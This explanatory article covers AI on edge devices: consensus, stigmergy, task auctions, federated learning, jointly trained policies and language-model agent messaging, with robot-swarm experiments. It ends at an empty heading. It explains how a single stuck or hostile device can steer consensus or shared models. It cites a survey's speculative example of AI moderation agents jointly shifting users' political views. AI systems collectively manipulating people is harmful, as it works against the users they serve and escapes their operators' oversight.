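# Distributed AI on edge devices: unplanned coordination and its safety consequences

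## What distributed and embedded AI is

Distributed and embedded AI is AI that runs inside many separate machines, such as cars, robots, vehicle chargers, network equipment and household appliances, rather than in one central data centre. Each machine senses its surroundings and acts on them, which changes the conditions for neighbouring machines. For example, a traffic signal that stays green longer sends more cars to the next junction. A car that starts charging leaves less power for the car beside it.

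An edge device is a machine that computes where data are produced or actions take place. Embedded AI is a trained model built into such a device and used to sense, decide or control. A component is one AI-enabled part of a larger system. A collective is any set of components whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as one system. A fleet is a collective of many similar devices that one operator runs on largely the same software. Components coordinate when their actions depend on one another in a regular way.

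*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on edge devices, distinguishes edge-based AI, in which the device processes its data itself, from cloud-based AI, in which the device sends its data to remote servers for analysis.

### One street, three places to compute

One example of distributed AI is a city street at six in the evening. Each automated car runs models that recognise pedestrians and choose its path for the next few seconds. A controller at each junction counts vehicles through a camera and sets the length of the green phase. Eight chargers along the kerb share a cable that cannot supply them all at full power. Mobile network base stations adjust their transmitting power as demand shifts along the street. Four different companies may own these machines, and none of them sells the combined system.

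The street is invented, but research groups have designed and tested versions of several of its parts. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies of systems built from language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out through a software tool or a device, and reads the result. In one of the studies, Dif and colleagues designed a system for electric vehicles with three separate agents for security threats, charge estimation, and battery or system anomalies. In another, Salama and colleagues put an agent that predicts traffic into the controller of a mobile radio network.

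Computation for such a street can run on the device, on a nearby server or in the cloud. In the reference model that Moghaddam and colleagues derived from their 45 studies, the device layer holds sensors, actuators and compact models for immediate responses. The middle layer, which might sit in a roadside cabinet or at a base station, holds routers, caches and the software that assigns tasks locally. The cloud handles heavy planning and fleet-wide jobs, such as retraining the fleet's model. Devices send filtered observations up through these layers and receive policies, models and workflows in return. A faulty model sent down this way can reach every device in a fleet.

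*TriCloudEdge* (2026) gives an example of a task that uses all three layers. A cheap device passes a visitor's face to a nearby server, which tries to identify the person. If the server finds no match, it forwards the request to the cloud. The answer comes back to the device and triggers an actuator.

### Why computation moves to the device, and what it costs

The plainest reason to compute locally is to reduce delay. *Beyond Scaling*, a position paper by Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) that argues for running personal agents on devices, estimates that each step in a cloud system adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of network overhead. A car at 50 km/h travels roughly 3 to 7 metres in that time. For an agent, the overhead recurs at every step, so a task of 50 to 100 actions, which the paper considers common, would involve 10 to 50 seconds of waiting. These figures come from advocates, and using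 a nearby server would reduce the delay considerably.

Local processing also saves bandwidth, since a junction camera that sends a vehicle count needs far less of it than one that sends video. A controller that decides locally keeps working when the connection drops. Images of faces and number plates can also stay where the camera took them. Privacy is the stated motive for local processing in many of the surveyed designs, but Moghaddam and colleagues found that only two of the 45 studies measured it directly, for example by rates of leakage or disclosure.

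Small devices can run only small models. According to *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026), microcontrollers (the single-chip computers inside sensors and appliances) typically have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. A language model with one billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, needs about 500 megabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. These chips therefore run heavily compressed networks that do one narrow task, such as detecting a keyword or an unusual vibration. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) puts their power budget in milliwatts or even microwatts. *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026) gives about 200 milliwatts as the practical limit for most edge systems, though this figure fits battery-powered sensors much better than cars.

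Phones and roadside computers can hold a language model, but heat and speed limit what it can do there. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with the same prompt twenty times in a row on several devices and measured speed in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one by one. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs and settled near 23.7 tokens per second. The Hailo-10H, a low-power accelerator chip, held a steady 6.9 tokens per second on less than 2 watts, while an RTX 4050 graphics processor reached 131.7 on 34.1 watts. At these rates, a plan of 100 tokens takes about 4 seconds on the warm phone and more than 14 on the Hailo chip. Other models and prompts would give other numbers, but delays of that order are too long for a braking loop. On the street, fast reactions have to come from small specialised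 networks, while a language-model agent handles slower tasks, such as reserving a charger.

Smaller language models answer faster. In phone tests reported in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was slow to start and used much energy per token, while a half-billion-parameter Qwen model produced its first token almost immediately. How much less capable a smaller model is depends on the task. Tian and colleagues point to a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on structured tool use, but they concede that a small model caught in a loop of failed attempts lacks the capacity to get out of it. For a group of devices, this limitation matters more than the benchmark result, because a device on a shared street regularly meets situations that other devices have just created.

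A device that acts alone and quickly has only partial information about its surroundings, and better chips will not change that. The car's camera cannot see the queue around the corner. A charger measures its own current, but not the total on the shared cable unless someone has connected it to a meter there. A central computer with every sensor feed could in principle work out the state of the whole street.

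### Order that nobody arranged

Regular patterns can form on such a street without a central controller. Order that arises from local interactions like these is called self-organisation. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a collective that none of its components shows alone. Writers often use the two terms as synonyms, but *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes them. It defines emergence as requiring a coherent pattern at the level of the whole that arises over time from interactions between the parts and is new with respect to any single part. Self-organisation requires a system to acquire and keep a structure without outside control.

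Emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. Air pressure in a tyre is emergent because it arises from the collisions of molecules, none of which has a pressure, but the molecules do not self-organise, since no new structure forms. Conversely, the eight chargers could elect a leader from among themselves to draw up a timetable for all of them. The group would have organised itself, but on De Wolf and Holvoet's account the resulting pattern would not be emergent, because it would be stored in the leader's memory as an explicit plan.

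De Wolf and Holvoet give the traffic jam as an example of emergence. A jam remains while individual cars leave and others take their place. They list this persistence as a strength, since the failure of one part does not destroy the whole. It can also be a safety problem, because if a harmful pattern has formed among devices, repairing or replacing any one of them may leave the pattern intact.

Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, is more sceptical of the category. He declines to define self-organisation and treats it as a way of describing a system, useful when the observer wants to relate individual behaviour to a global result. He contrasts self-organising systems with centralised ones, where one or a few elements control the rest, and with merely distributed ones, where each element solves its share of the problem without needing the others. For example, a system of a hundred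 cameras is merely distributed if each camera counts the cars in one lane and someone adds up the totals.

Gershenson's measure of order shows why "organised" is no compliment. It starts from Shannon's entropy,

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i and K is a positive constant. Low H means high organisation. Suppose that cars on the street can begin charging in any of four half-hour slots, and take K = 1 and logarithms to base 2. If the cars spread evenly, each slot has probability 1/4 and H is 2 bits. If every car begins in the same slot, H is 0. By this measure the most organised street is the one where all the cars charge at once, which is the worst outcome for the cable. The answer also changes with the observer's categories, a point Gershenson stresses: an observer who lumps the four slots together as "evening" gets H = 0 in both cases and sees no difference at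 all.

### Designed, unplanned or merely simultaneous

When twenty cars on the street do the same thing at the same moment, there are three quite different explanations, and accounts of such events often mix them up. A piece of notation helps to keep them apart. Song, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Networked AI*, propose large networks of adapting agents under a supervising layer, a vision of future systems rather than a record of existing ones. They describe each agent by an update rule, which in slightly altered letters reads

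sᵢ(t+1) = Fᵢ(sᵢ(t), Zᵢ(t), E(t), uᵢ(t)).

Here sᵢ is the state of agent i, Zᵢ is what it receives from its neighbours, E is the environment, and uᵢ is a control signal from a higher level. Fᵢ is the agent's software.

In designed coordination, engineers specify the messages Zᵢ or the control signal uᵢ to produce the joint result. For example, traffic signals along an avenue exchange their timings so that a group of cars meets one green light after another. The pattern may still go wrong, but the engineers can describe the pattern they intended.

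Unplanned coordination happens through the environment and needs no messages. To capture it, the formula must also include E's dependence on what the agents did a moment earlier. Suppose navigation software from three manufacturers detects a queue on the main road and sends cars down the same side street. The queue shrinks, the side street fills, and the next update sends the cars back. Each car's route depends in a regular way on the routes of the others, though no engineer wrote a rule that links them.

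In a common-cause failure, devices fail at the same time because of a shared cause, not because they affect one another. For example, a faulty map update might reach a thousand cars in one fleet at once and stop them all. The cars share the same Fᵢ, or the same bad input, and each would have stopped even if the other 999 had been off the road. This does not meet De Wolf and Holvoet's condition for emergence, which requires parts to interact rather than merely run in parallel. When many of one operator's robotaxis stop together, it can look like collective behaviour but may only be a common-cause failure.

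An investigator can sort most cases by imagining each device alone on an empty copy of the street, with the same software and outside inputs. If the device would still misbehave, the investigator should look for a shared cause. If it would not, interaction produced the behaviour, and the design documents will show whether anybody intended it. Real events can pass from one kind to another. For example, cars that stopped because of a bad update block a junction, and cars from other makers, with good maps, then queue and divert around them.

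### How far such collectives exist

Engineers expected large numbers of self-managing devices long before language models. In 2001, IBM launched its autonomic computing programme, which aimed to build computers that configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves while people set only general policies. In the following years, a German research programme called organic computing extended the idea to large collections of devices with sensors and actuators. Its observer/controller design added a supervisor meant to keep the devices' self-organisation within limits.

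Moghaddam and colleagues surveyed research on the language-model version of the idea. They searched four databases for work up to March 2026 and found 915 records, or 831 without duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 74, and reading the full papers left 43. They then added two background papers on training methods that they found by following citations. They acknowledge that their rules, read strictly, would have excluded these two, but say that including them does not change any of the gaps they found.

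They sort the resulting 45 studies into five architecture families. The largest, with 14 studies, covers what agent teams would need, such as communication, memory and the transfer of tasks between machines, but doesn't build the teams themselves. Ten studies pair a small local model with a large cloud model. Nine use a planner that splits a goal into subtasks for worker agents. Seven place teams of specialised agents close to the sensors, and five spread the training itself across devices. All seven sensor-side teams ran on physical devices, whereas four of the nine planner designs were tested only in simulations or on datasets, and a fifth had no experiment.

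The survey separately distinguishes six deployment patterns, based on where the work runs. Five studies fall under two patterns, and two studies fall under none.

| Deployment pattern | Studies | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 7 | Reasoning and action stay on the device or a local node |
| Edge first, cloud when needed | 10 | Difficulty or low confidence triggers a call to a larger model |
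| Hierarchical | 16 | A scheduler spreads roles and subtasks over device, server and cloud |
| Federated adaptation | 5 | Devices share the work of training or fine-tuning |
| Continuity and migration | 3 | An agent's memory or reachable address moves with it |
| Gated control | 7 | A policy check, risk check or person must approve an action first |

Twenty-nine of the 45 studies tested their systems on physical hardware, often Nvidia's Jetson boards, smartphones or Raspberry Pi computers. Twelve relied on simulations or datasets, two used production data and two had no experiment. Most of the local models were open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In simulation, the mobile-network agent of Salama and colleagues had no outages under high load, while a fixed-power baseline had an outage rate of 8.4%. On hardware, a smart-home system by Jeong and Woo completed 82.2% of general tasks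 and 76.6% of complex ones.

Testing on a testbed is still some way from deployment on a street. The two studies with production data concern repair software for business reports and the serving of models in cloud data centres, and neither involves devices in a street or a home. Only six studies share code or data, and only 15 removed parts of their own system to see which mattered. No team in the survey reorganises itself while running. None of the three studies on continuity tested what happens when a vehicle passes from one base station to the next or loses its connection, though both are routine on a street.

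So the published record contains prototypes whose designers fixed the roles in advance, but no field experience with language-model collectives on everyday devices. Such collectives may still exist, because Moghaddam and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work that uses the vocabulary of agents, so a company's unpublished product would not appear. They also deliberately left out the older kinds of embedded AI that already steer cars and manage networks. And because they counted only systems whose components cooperate on a task, their survey could not cover products from rival makers that interfere with one another by accident on the same street.

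## How devices coordinate without a central controller

Products from rival makers may operate on the same street without having been designed to work together. But when one team designs all the devices, or several makers adopt a common standard, every device can follow a rule that produces a joint result without a central controller. These rules differ mainly in what information a device needs from the others while it runs. This may be a number, a mark on the ground, a bid, a set of model weights or a sentence. Some devices need no information from the others because they learned to coordinate during training.

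### Agreeing on a number

A consensus algorithm is a rule by which devices reach a common value by exchanging values with their neighbours, meaning the devices they can hear directly. Suppose that sensors along a road measure the air temperature and have to agree on the average. At every step, sensor i receives its neighbours' current values, computes

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + e Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)),

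and sends out the result. Here xᵢ(t) is the value that sensor i holds at step t, and e is the step size. The weight aᵢⱼ is, in the simplest case, 1 if sensors i and j can hear each other and 0 if they can't. A sensor whose neighbours hold higher values therefore moves up a little, and one whose neighbours hold lower values moves down.

*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) analyses networks in which each device repeatedly adds up the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, then changes its value by e times that sum. The paper proves that all values converge to the average of the starting values if the links run both ways and connect the whole network, and e is between 0 and 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any device has. The average stays the same because whatever one device gains from a neighbour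 in a step, the neighbour loses. The limit on e prevents overshooting. For example, if two devices hold 20 and 30 and e is 1, they swap values at every step and never converge.

The speed depends on how the devices are linked, which engineers summarise in a matrix called the graph Laplacian. It has each device's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two devices share a link, and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, λ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity. It is 0 if the network has split into separate pieces and grows as the network becomes better connected. For small e, each step multiplies the disagreement by at most 1 − eλ₂. *Tree Codes Improve Convergence Rate of Consensus Over Erasure Channels* (2012) gives the exact worst-case factor as the larger of 1 − eλ₂ and eλₙ − 1, where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue.

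Take four sensors in a line that read 20, 22, 24 and 30. Their average is 24. The inner sensors have two neighbours each, so Δ is 2 and any e below 0.5 is sure to work. With e = 0.3 the values develop like this:

| Step | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| 12 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 24.5 |

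The third sensor started at the right answer, 24, but moved away from it because it had no way to detect that 24 was right. For this line λ₂ is about 0.586, so each step multiplies the disagreement by 1 − 0.3 × 0.586, or about 0.82, and a tenfold reduction takes about 12 steps. The 1/Δ condition is stricter than necessary here, since this line converges for any e below about 0.586. It converges fastest at e = 0.5, where the factor is 0.71 and a tenfold reduction takes only 7 steps. At e = 0.6, however, eλₙ − 1 is about 1.05 and the disagreement grows. The fastest setting is close to an unstable one, which is a good reason to accept a slower rule.

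Adding links helps more than improving the step size. If all four sensors were linked to each other, λ₂ would be 4, and with e still at 0.3 a tenfold reduction would take two steps. A few long-distance links can also help a great deal. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a network of 1,000 devices with ten neighbours each, where rewiring some local links at random increased λ₂ by a factor of more than 1,500. *Fast Convergence Time Synchronization in Wireless Sensor Networks Based on Average Consensus* (2022) applies the same relation between λ₂ and convergence speed to clocks, which devices must align before they can compare time-stamped readings.

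*Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* points out that a few well-connected devices slow an uneven network by forcing all the others to take small steps. Under the 1/Δ condition, one roadside unit with 100 neighbours keeps e below 0.01 for every device. Links that come and go can slow agreement even more. For a common variant, in which each device takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours', the same paper proves that the worst-case time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of devices. This happens when larger networks need more time for their changing links to connect every device. Ordinary traffic may never come near this worst case, but moving cars do make and lose links all the time.

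### One stuck sensor

Now suppose the fourth sensor jams and sends 30 forever, whatever values it receives. The other three still follow the rule, and they can settle only where each one's value equals the average of its neighbours' values. The first sensor's value must then equal the second's, the second's must equal the third's, and the third's must equal the fourth's, which is 30. So all three converge to 30. After 38 steps they hold about 29.0, 29.2 and 29.6. If the fourth sensor had jammed at 90, they would have converged to 90.

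A bad reading from a sensor that otherwise follows the rule does far less damage. If the fourth sensor had started at 70 by mistake and then averaged normally, the group would have settled at 34, because an error of 40 spread over four devices adds 10 to each. The harm from the jammed sensor has no such limit because the sensor adds its error again at every step.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) calls an agent whose value never changes "stubborn". A group can still reach consensus with one stubborn agent, but not with two that hold different values. If the ends of the line jam at 20 and 30, the inner sensors settle at about 23.3 and 26.7. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) explains that each of the other devices ends at a weighted average of the fixed values. The speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the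 Laplacian after the rows and columns of the fixed devices are removed. In the example with one jammed sensor, this eigenvalue is about 0.2, so the distance to the final value is multiplied by 0.94 at each step. The group therefore drifts to the wrong value about three times more slowly than it would have agreed on the right one, which gives a monitor some time to notice.

The same paper uses "stubborn agent" and "leader" as two names for one thing. An engineer can steer the whole group by holding one device at a chosen value, and so can an intruder who controls that device. Nothing in the basic rule distinguishes the engineer from the intruder, although some variants tolerate a limited number of faulty devices.

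Lost messages cause an error that is harder to notice. If the fourth sensor misses its neighbour's message in the first step, it stays at 30 while the third sensor still moves up to 25.2. The total is now 97.8 instead of 96, so the group will agree on 24.45 instead of 24. Agreement among the devices therefore does not show that their common value is correct.

### Traces in a shared environment

Devices can also coordinate without messaging one another directly. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) describes stigmergy, in which robots sense changes that other robots have made to the environment and adjust their own behaviour. Ants do this with scent trails. A delivery robot might do it by marking a blocked pavement on a shared map.

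A device receives the strength of the marks around it, computes a direction or an action from them, and "sends" only by leaving a mark of its own. Designers usually let marks fade, so that old information disappears. A simple rule is

m(t+1) = (1 − r) m(t) + d(t),

where m is the strength of the mark, r is the share that fades in each step, and d is what passing devices add. If r is 0.1 and one device passes at every step, adding 1, the mark levels off at 10. Once the traffic stops, the mark halves in about seven steps. Slow fading leads devices to follow outdated marks, and fast fading removes the marks before anyone finds them.

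Marks attract devices, which leave more marks, and no choice of r entirely removes this feedback loop. Nanowerk (2026) shows this in robots that lay down and respond to light signals called photormones, after the pheromones of ants. The robots gathered material into structures and excavated together, but some got trapped in their own light fields. According to Harvard SEAS, the engineering school whose researchers built them, the robots assemble and dismantle structures without a blueprint, using only environmental cues and minimal physical rules. An engineer can adjust whether they tend to build or dig, but this does not determine where each piece will end up.

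Short signals can coordinate timing in a similar way. Schupp and colleagues modelled robots that each run a clock up to a threshold f, flash a light and start again from zero. When one robot flashes, every other robot multiplies its clock by a number α greater than 1, and any clock that reaches f resets at once. With f = 1 and α = 1.2, a robot at 0.9 passes the threshold and resets with the one that flashed, while a robot at 0.5 only moves to 0.6 and joins later. Eventually all the robots flash together, though the program contains no explicit instruction to synchronise. Synchrony was the aim here, unlike with the chargers on their shared cable.

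### Auctions for tasks

When exactly one device has to do a job, a task auction works better than averages or trails. Suppose that a street has two delivery robots and two parcels. A device announces the job of delivering one parcel, and every robot that receives the announcement computes and sends back a bid, such as its travel time in minutes. The announcing device then gives the job to the lowest bidder. Any device can announce a job.

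The result of an auction is easy to explain afterwards because every assignment has a list of bids, but it may not be a good result. Suppose robot A needs 2 minutes for the first parcel and 3 for the second, while robot B needs 3 and 10. If the first parcel is auctioned first, A wins it with a bid of 2 and B must take the second for 10, a total of 12 minutes. The opposite assignment takes 6. Auctioning both parcels together would find the faster assignment, but the number of possible bundles doubles with every additional parcel, so practical systems usually settle for less than the best assignment.

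Without an announcing device, the robots can settle the auction by a form of consensus. Each robot stores the lowest bid it has received, with the bidder's name, and passes it on. Once the lowest bid has reached every robot, they all identify the same winner. If the network has split in two, each half selects its own winner and two robots drive to the same parcel. Auctions also depend on accurate and honest bids. A robot with a bad battery estimate may win jobs it cannot finish, and one with a selfish owner may bid high to avoid work.

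### Models trained from many devices

Federated learning coordinates what devices learn and leaves their momentary actions alone. Each device receives the current shared model, trains it for a while on its own data, and sends back the changed parameters. The data stay on the device. A server, or a group of neighbouring devices using a consensus rule, then combines the results, most simply by the weighted average

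w = Σₖ (nₖ/N) wₖ,

where wₖ is the model from device k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and N is the total number of examples. The server plays no part in moment-to-moment decisions, but a version that relies on one still has a central point of failure.

Averaging works best when devices see similar conditions. Suppose that 1,000 cars with equal amounts of data learn a factor by which to lengthen their braking distance. Nine hundred drive on dry roads and learn 1.0, while a hundred drive in snow and learn 2.0. The average is 1.1, which is nearly right for the majority and dangerous for the cars in snow. A real network has millions of parameters and can learn to recognise snow, so averaging rarely loses this much, but conditions that few devices meet still have little influence on the average. Tian and colleagues, who favour pooling what devices learn, say that globally averaged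 models for personal agents do systematically worse on the unusual parts of a user's work.

A plain average also gives a single device unlimited influence. One car among a thousand can shift the shared factor by 1 if it reports a value that is off by 1,000. Designers can cap the size of each contribution, which limits an attacker's influence but also reduces the influence of honest devices in unusual places.

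### Policies trained together and run alone

Devices can coordinate without exchanging anything while they operate. In joint training with local execution, engineers train several policies together, usually in a simulator. A policy is the part of the software that turns an observation into an action. The training algorithm has access to every device's observations and actions, and it adjusts all the policies to raise one shared score. After deployment, each device receives only its own observations, runs its own policy and need not send anything. In the update rule from Song and colleagues, the input from the neighbours can be empty, and the coordination is built into the agent's software Fᵢ.

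To make this work, a common method writes the team's score as a sum of separate terms, one per device:

Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂).

If the group's score is a sum of one term per device, each device can choose the action that maximises its own term, and together the choices maximise the total. But some tasks have scores that can't be written as such a sum. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. In any sum of separate terms, the scores for left-left and right-right must add up to the same total as the scores for left-right and right-left, but here the totals are 2 and 0. Later methods combine the terms in richer ways, and even the simple method may settle on one side by chance, but the task itself gives no reason to prefer either side.

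Joint training tends to fail when devices meet partners they did not train with. For example, one manufacturer's robots may learn to keep left while another's learn to keep right. Each group passes every test with its own robots, but robots from different groups block each other every time they meet, even though they all run as trained. A software update that retrains only half of a fleet can cause the same problem. Since the convention is not recorded in any document or message, engineers can find it only by watching the robots or testing them with unfamiliar partners.

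### Messages between language-model agents

Language-model agents can communicate in plain sentences, so they can handle requests that no engineer listed beforehand. Tian and colleagues note that a phone, a computer and a wearable device each observe a different part of the user's situation, so an agent on one device often needs information from another. The agent adds each message it receives to its model's input text, generates a reply or an action, and sends the result on.

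Several technology companies have proposed standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) connect agents to one another. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says that these protocols provide the channels but leave open what agents should communicate, why they would do so and how to make the interaction reliable. For example, a charger's agent might ask a car's agent to "wait until later", and the car's agent might agree. If one agent treats "later" as ten minutes from now and the other treats it as midnight, the agreement fails even though the protocol delivered both messages correctly, and the delivery records won't show the failure.

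The other limit is the resources and time that model calls take. Tian and colleagues criticise frameworks designed for the cloud for starting helper agents freely, because on a small device each call drains the battery, uses memory and generates heat. At the speeds that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured, six messages of 100 tokens each would take about 25 seconds on a warm phone and nearly a minute and a half on the Hailo chip. Two cars that meet at a junction can't wait that long, so they need a fixed signal or a right-of-way rule.

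### A thousand robots on a table

Researchers usually assume that devices work when they write formulas for coordination. In 2014, a team at Harvard tested coordination among 1,024 robots that often malfunctioned. The robots, called Kilobots, were small and cheap. They used vibrating motors to slide around and could not measure how far they had gone. They exchanged infrared messages over about 10 centimetres by reflecting light off the table. A robot could estimate how far away a neighbour was from the brightness of the signal, but could not tell which direction it was in.

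Every robot carried the same program and an image of the shape the group had to form. Four specially programmed seed robots marked the starting point. A count spread from them through the crowd, with each robot taking a number one higher than that of its neighbour closer to the seeds. Robots at the outer edge used these numbers to work out that they were free to move, and a random draw let only some of them leave at once, to avoid congestion. A moving robot followed the edge of the crowd until it reached the seeds. There it measured its distance to at least three robots that already had coordinates and calculated its own position. Once inside the shape, it stopped for good when it was about to leave the shape again or came up against a parked robot with the same count.

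The full group formed two shapes, taking about 12 hours for each. The team ran 11 further experiments with smaller groups, and every trial finished without human help. The researchers also proved that the algorithm works for simple connected shapes, with some restrictions. The proof assumes that the robots work correctly, but when a thousand real robots run for many hours, rare faults occur routinely. A robot with a dead motor could block those behind it. If one robot pushed another aside, the displaced robot would keep sending false coordinates, like the jammed sensor in the line. The robots had no sensors to detect such faults in themselves, so the team had neighbours check for them. If the measured distance between two robots stopped matching their reported positions, the program triggered a correction.

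The robots produced two effects that idealised models of robot swarms had not predicted. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and passing robots knocked parked ones out of place and left sharp corners, which caused more collisions and made the edges still rougher. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar from run to run, but the designers had specified only the outline, and the arrangement of robots inside it varied considerably.

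The robots also needed the shape in advance. Michael Rubenstein, one of the designers, said in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that he eventually wanted robots that would form a bridge when they reached water, without a picture of one, but that nobody really understood how to do it. Harvard's light-following robots are a small step in that direction because they build from cues instead of a picture.

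Later groups have mostly been smaller but faster, with less help from their surroundings. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, flew 100 drones to separate destinations within a circle of 125 metres' radius, and up to 5,000 in simulation. Drone shows had already used more than 5,000 aircraft, but on pre-programmed paths with no way of resolving a conflict in the air. In the 2023 experiment, each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination several times a second and computed its next velocity as a sum:

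v = v(repulsion) + v(friction) + v(self-drive).

The self-drive term steers each drone towards its destination along a path that avoids its neighbours' expected tracks. Repulsion acts only within a set distance and strengthens as two drones get closer. Friction reduces differences in speed and direction between nearby drones, which damps oscillations in a crowd. Straight repulsion would often push drones back from their targets, so the designers angled it slightly. As a result, drones that meet head-on move sideways, and those flying the same way form lanes.

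An automated search in simulation chose the settings for these terms, so the evidence for their safety comes from runs rather than a proof. Some of the researchers also work for a drone company. The researchers say the main condition for the benefits to last is that everyone follows the common rules. Simpler tasks may not even need the broadcasts. Science of Intelligence's *David Mezey's work on the front page of Nature Portfolio's npj Robotics* describes a laboratory experiment in which ten ground robots moved as a group using only their cameras, without messages or information about their own positions.

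### What an engineer can predict

The mechanisms give an engineer very different amounts of certainty before the devices are switched on.

| Mechanism | Known in advance | Known only from trials |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The final value and a bound on the time | Effects of stuck devices and lost messages in the field |
| Stigmergy | How strong a mark gets and how long it lasts | Which pattern forms, and where |
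| Task auction | The winner, given the bids | How good the bids are and how much time the group wastes |
| Federated learning | How the updates combine | How well the shared model works on each device |
| Joint training, local execution | Which observations each device will use | The learned convention, and behaviour with new partners |
| Language-model messages | The format and the route | What the agents will agree to, and whether they mean the same by it |

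A group of devices can be hard to predict even when each one follows a short rule. The flashing robots of Schupp and colleagues have a one-line rule, yet a complete model of the group must cover every combination of the robots' states. With two states per robot, twenty robots have about a million combinations, not counting their continuously running clocks. Schupp and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated checking of a detailed swarm model was feasible only for fewer than four robots. Consensus is easier to predict because its rule is linear, so a few eigenvalues describe a network of any size. Those eigenvalues are no longer enough if an engineer adds a threshold or a learned model to the rule.

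Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one per 100 million hours, which he considers impossible to reach with current AI components. On that view, a learned component can propose a joint action, but something more predictable has to commit the devices to it. For example, the agents for an electric car and its charger could negotiate the evening's charging in natural language, then record the result as a bid with a start time, an end time and a current in amperes. Ordinary software can then check the current against the cable's limit without having to interpret the agents' conversation.

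## Whether a collective can acquire a goal nobody gave it

A check on a single charging agreement can catch a current that is too high for the cable, but it can't show whether thousands of acceptable agreements together steer the street towards a goal that none of the owners chose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses this possibility and distinguishes what a group can do from what it tends to bring about.

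An emergent capability is something a group can do that no member can do alone. An emergent goal is an aim that helps to predict what the group does but doesn't describe any member. Hammond and colleagues illustrate both with termites. A colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Treating the colony as if it wanted a mound also predicts a good deal of its behaviour, but treating a single termite that way doesn't help a biologist. A group could have an emergent goal without the capability to reach it, or a capability it has no tendency to use.

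According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer can ascribe a goal to a system if doing so helps predict what the system will do. The system needs no inner experience or written plan. Applied loosely, this standard would also give a river the goal of reaching the sea, so an observer should check what the system does when its usual route to the supposed goal is blocked.

Suppose that electricity for the eight chargers on the street costs more once their total load passes 50 kilowatts, and that the load settles just below this level every evening. An engineer switches two of them off. If the other six carry on as before, the total drops, and a list of their individual settings is enough to explain this. If the six raise their power until the total is back just under 50, describing the group as keeping its load just below 50 kilowatts predicts the increase, while the list does not.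 This description becomes more useful as the group works around more obstacles. The engineer must also check the software for a target for the total, because if every charger contains one, somebody did give the group its goal.

In their survey, Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a dangerous emergent goal. Moderation programs on a social network each try to raise engagement or filter unwanted posts, and together they systematically shift users' political views. As of early 2025, the researchers knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called the discussion speculative.

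### Information that only the whole carries

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a numerical test for the weaker claim that a group's behaviour is emergent at all. They start from the information, in bits, that two components X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y, and split it into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

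R is redundant information, which either component provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second components, respectively. S is synergy, the information available only from both components together.

Suppose that two chargers are each on half the time, independently of each other, and that a fuse blows when both are on. Checking both chargers shows for certain whether the fuse blows, which provides 0.81 bits of information. Checking only one provides 0.31 bits. A common rule sets R to the smaller of the amounts provided by each charger alone, which here are both 0.31. U₁ and U₂ are then 0, and S is the remaining 0.5.

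Suppose a faulty update stops every car in a fleet. Any one car provides as much information about the event as the whole fleet does, so all the information is redundant and S is 0. The measure therefore helps to distinguish a common-cause failure from behaviour that depends on several components together. But synergy alone proves little about goals. The two chargers in the fuse example have half a bit of synergy, yet neither responds to the other, and nobody would say that the pair has the goal of blowing the fuse. Riedl and Rosas consider behaviour emergent only if there is synergy about an outcome that matters to the task, and a goal would require more than that.

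The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a part, which outcome and timescale they choose, and which rule they use to define R. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine any of these choices. With six or more components, the full decomposition has too many terms to compute, so researchers analyze pairs or triples instead, or use cruder scores.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

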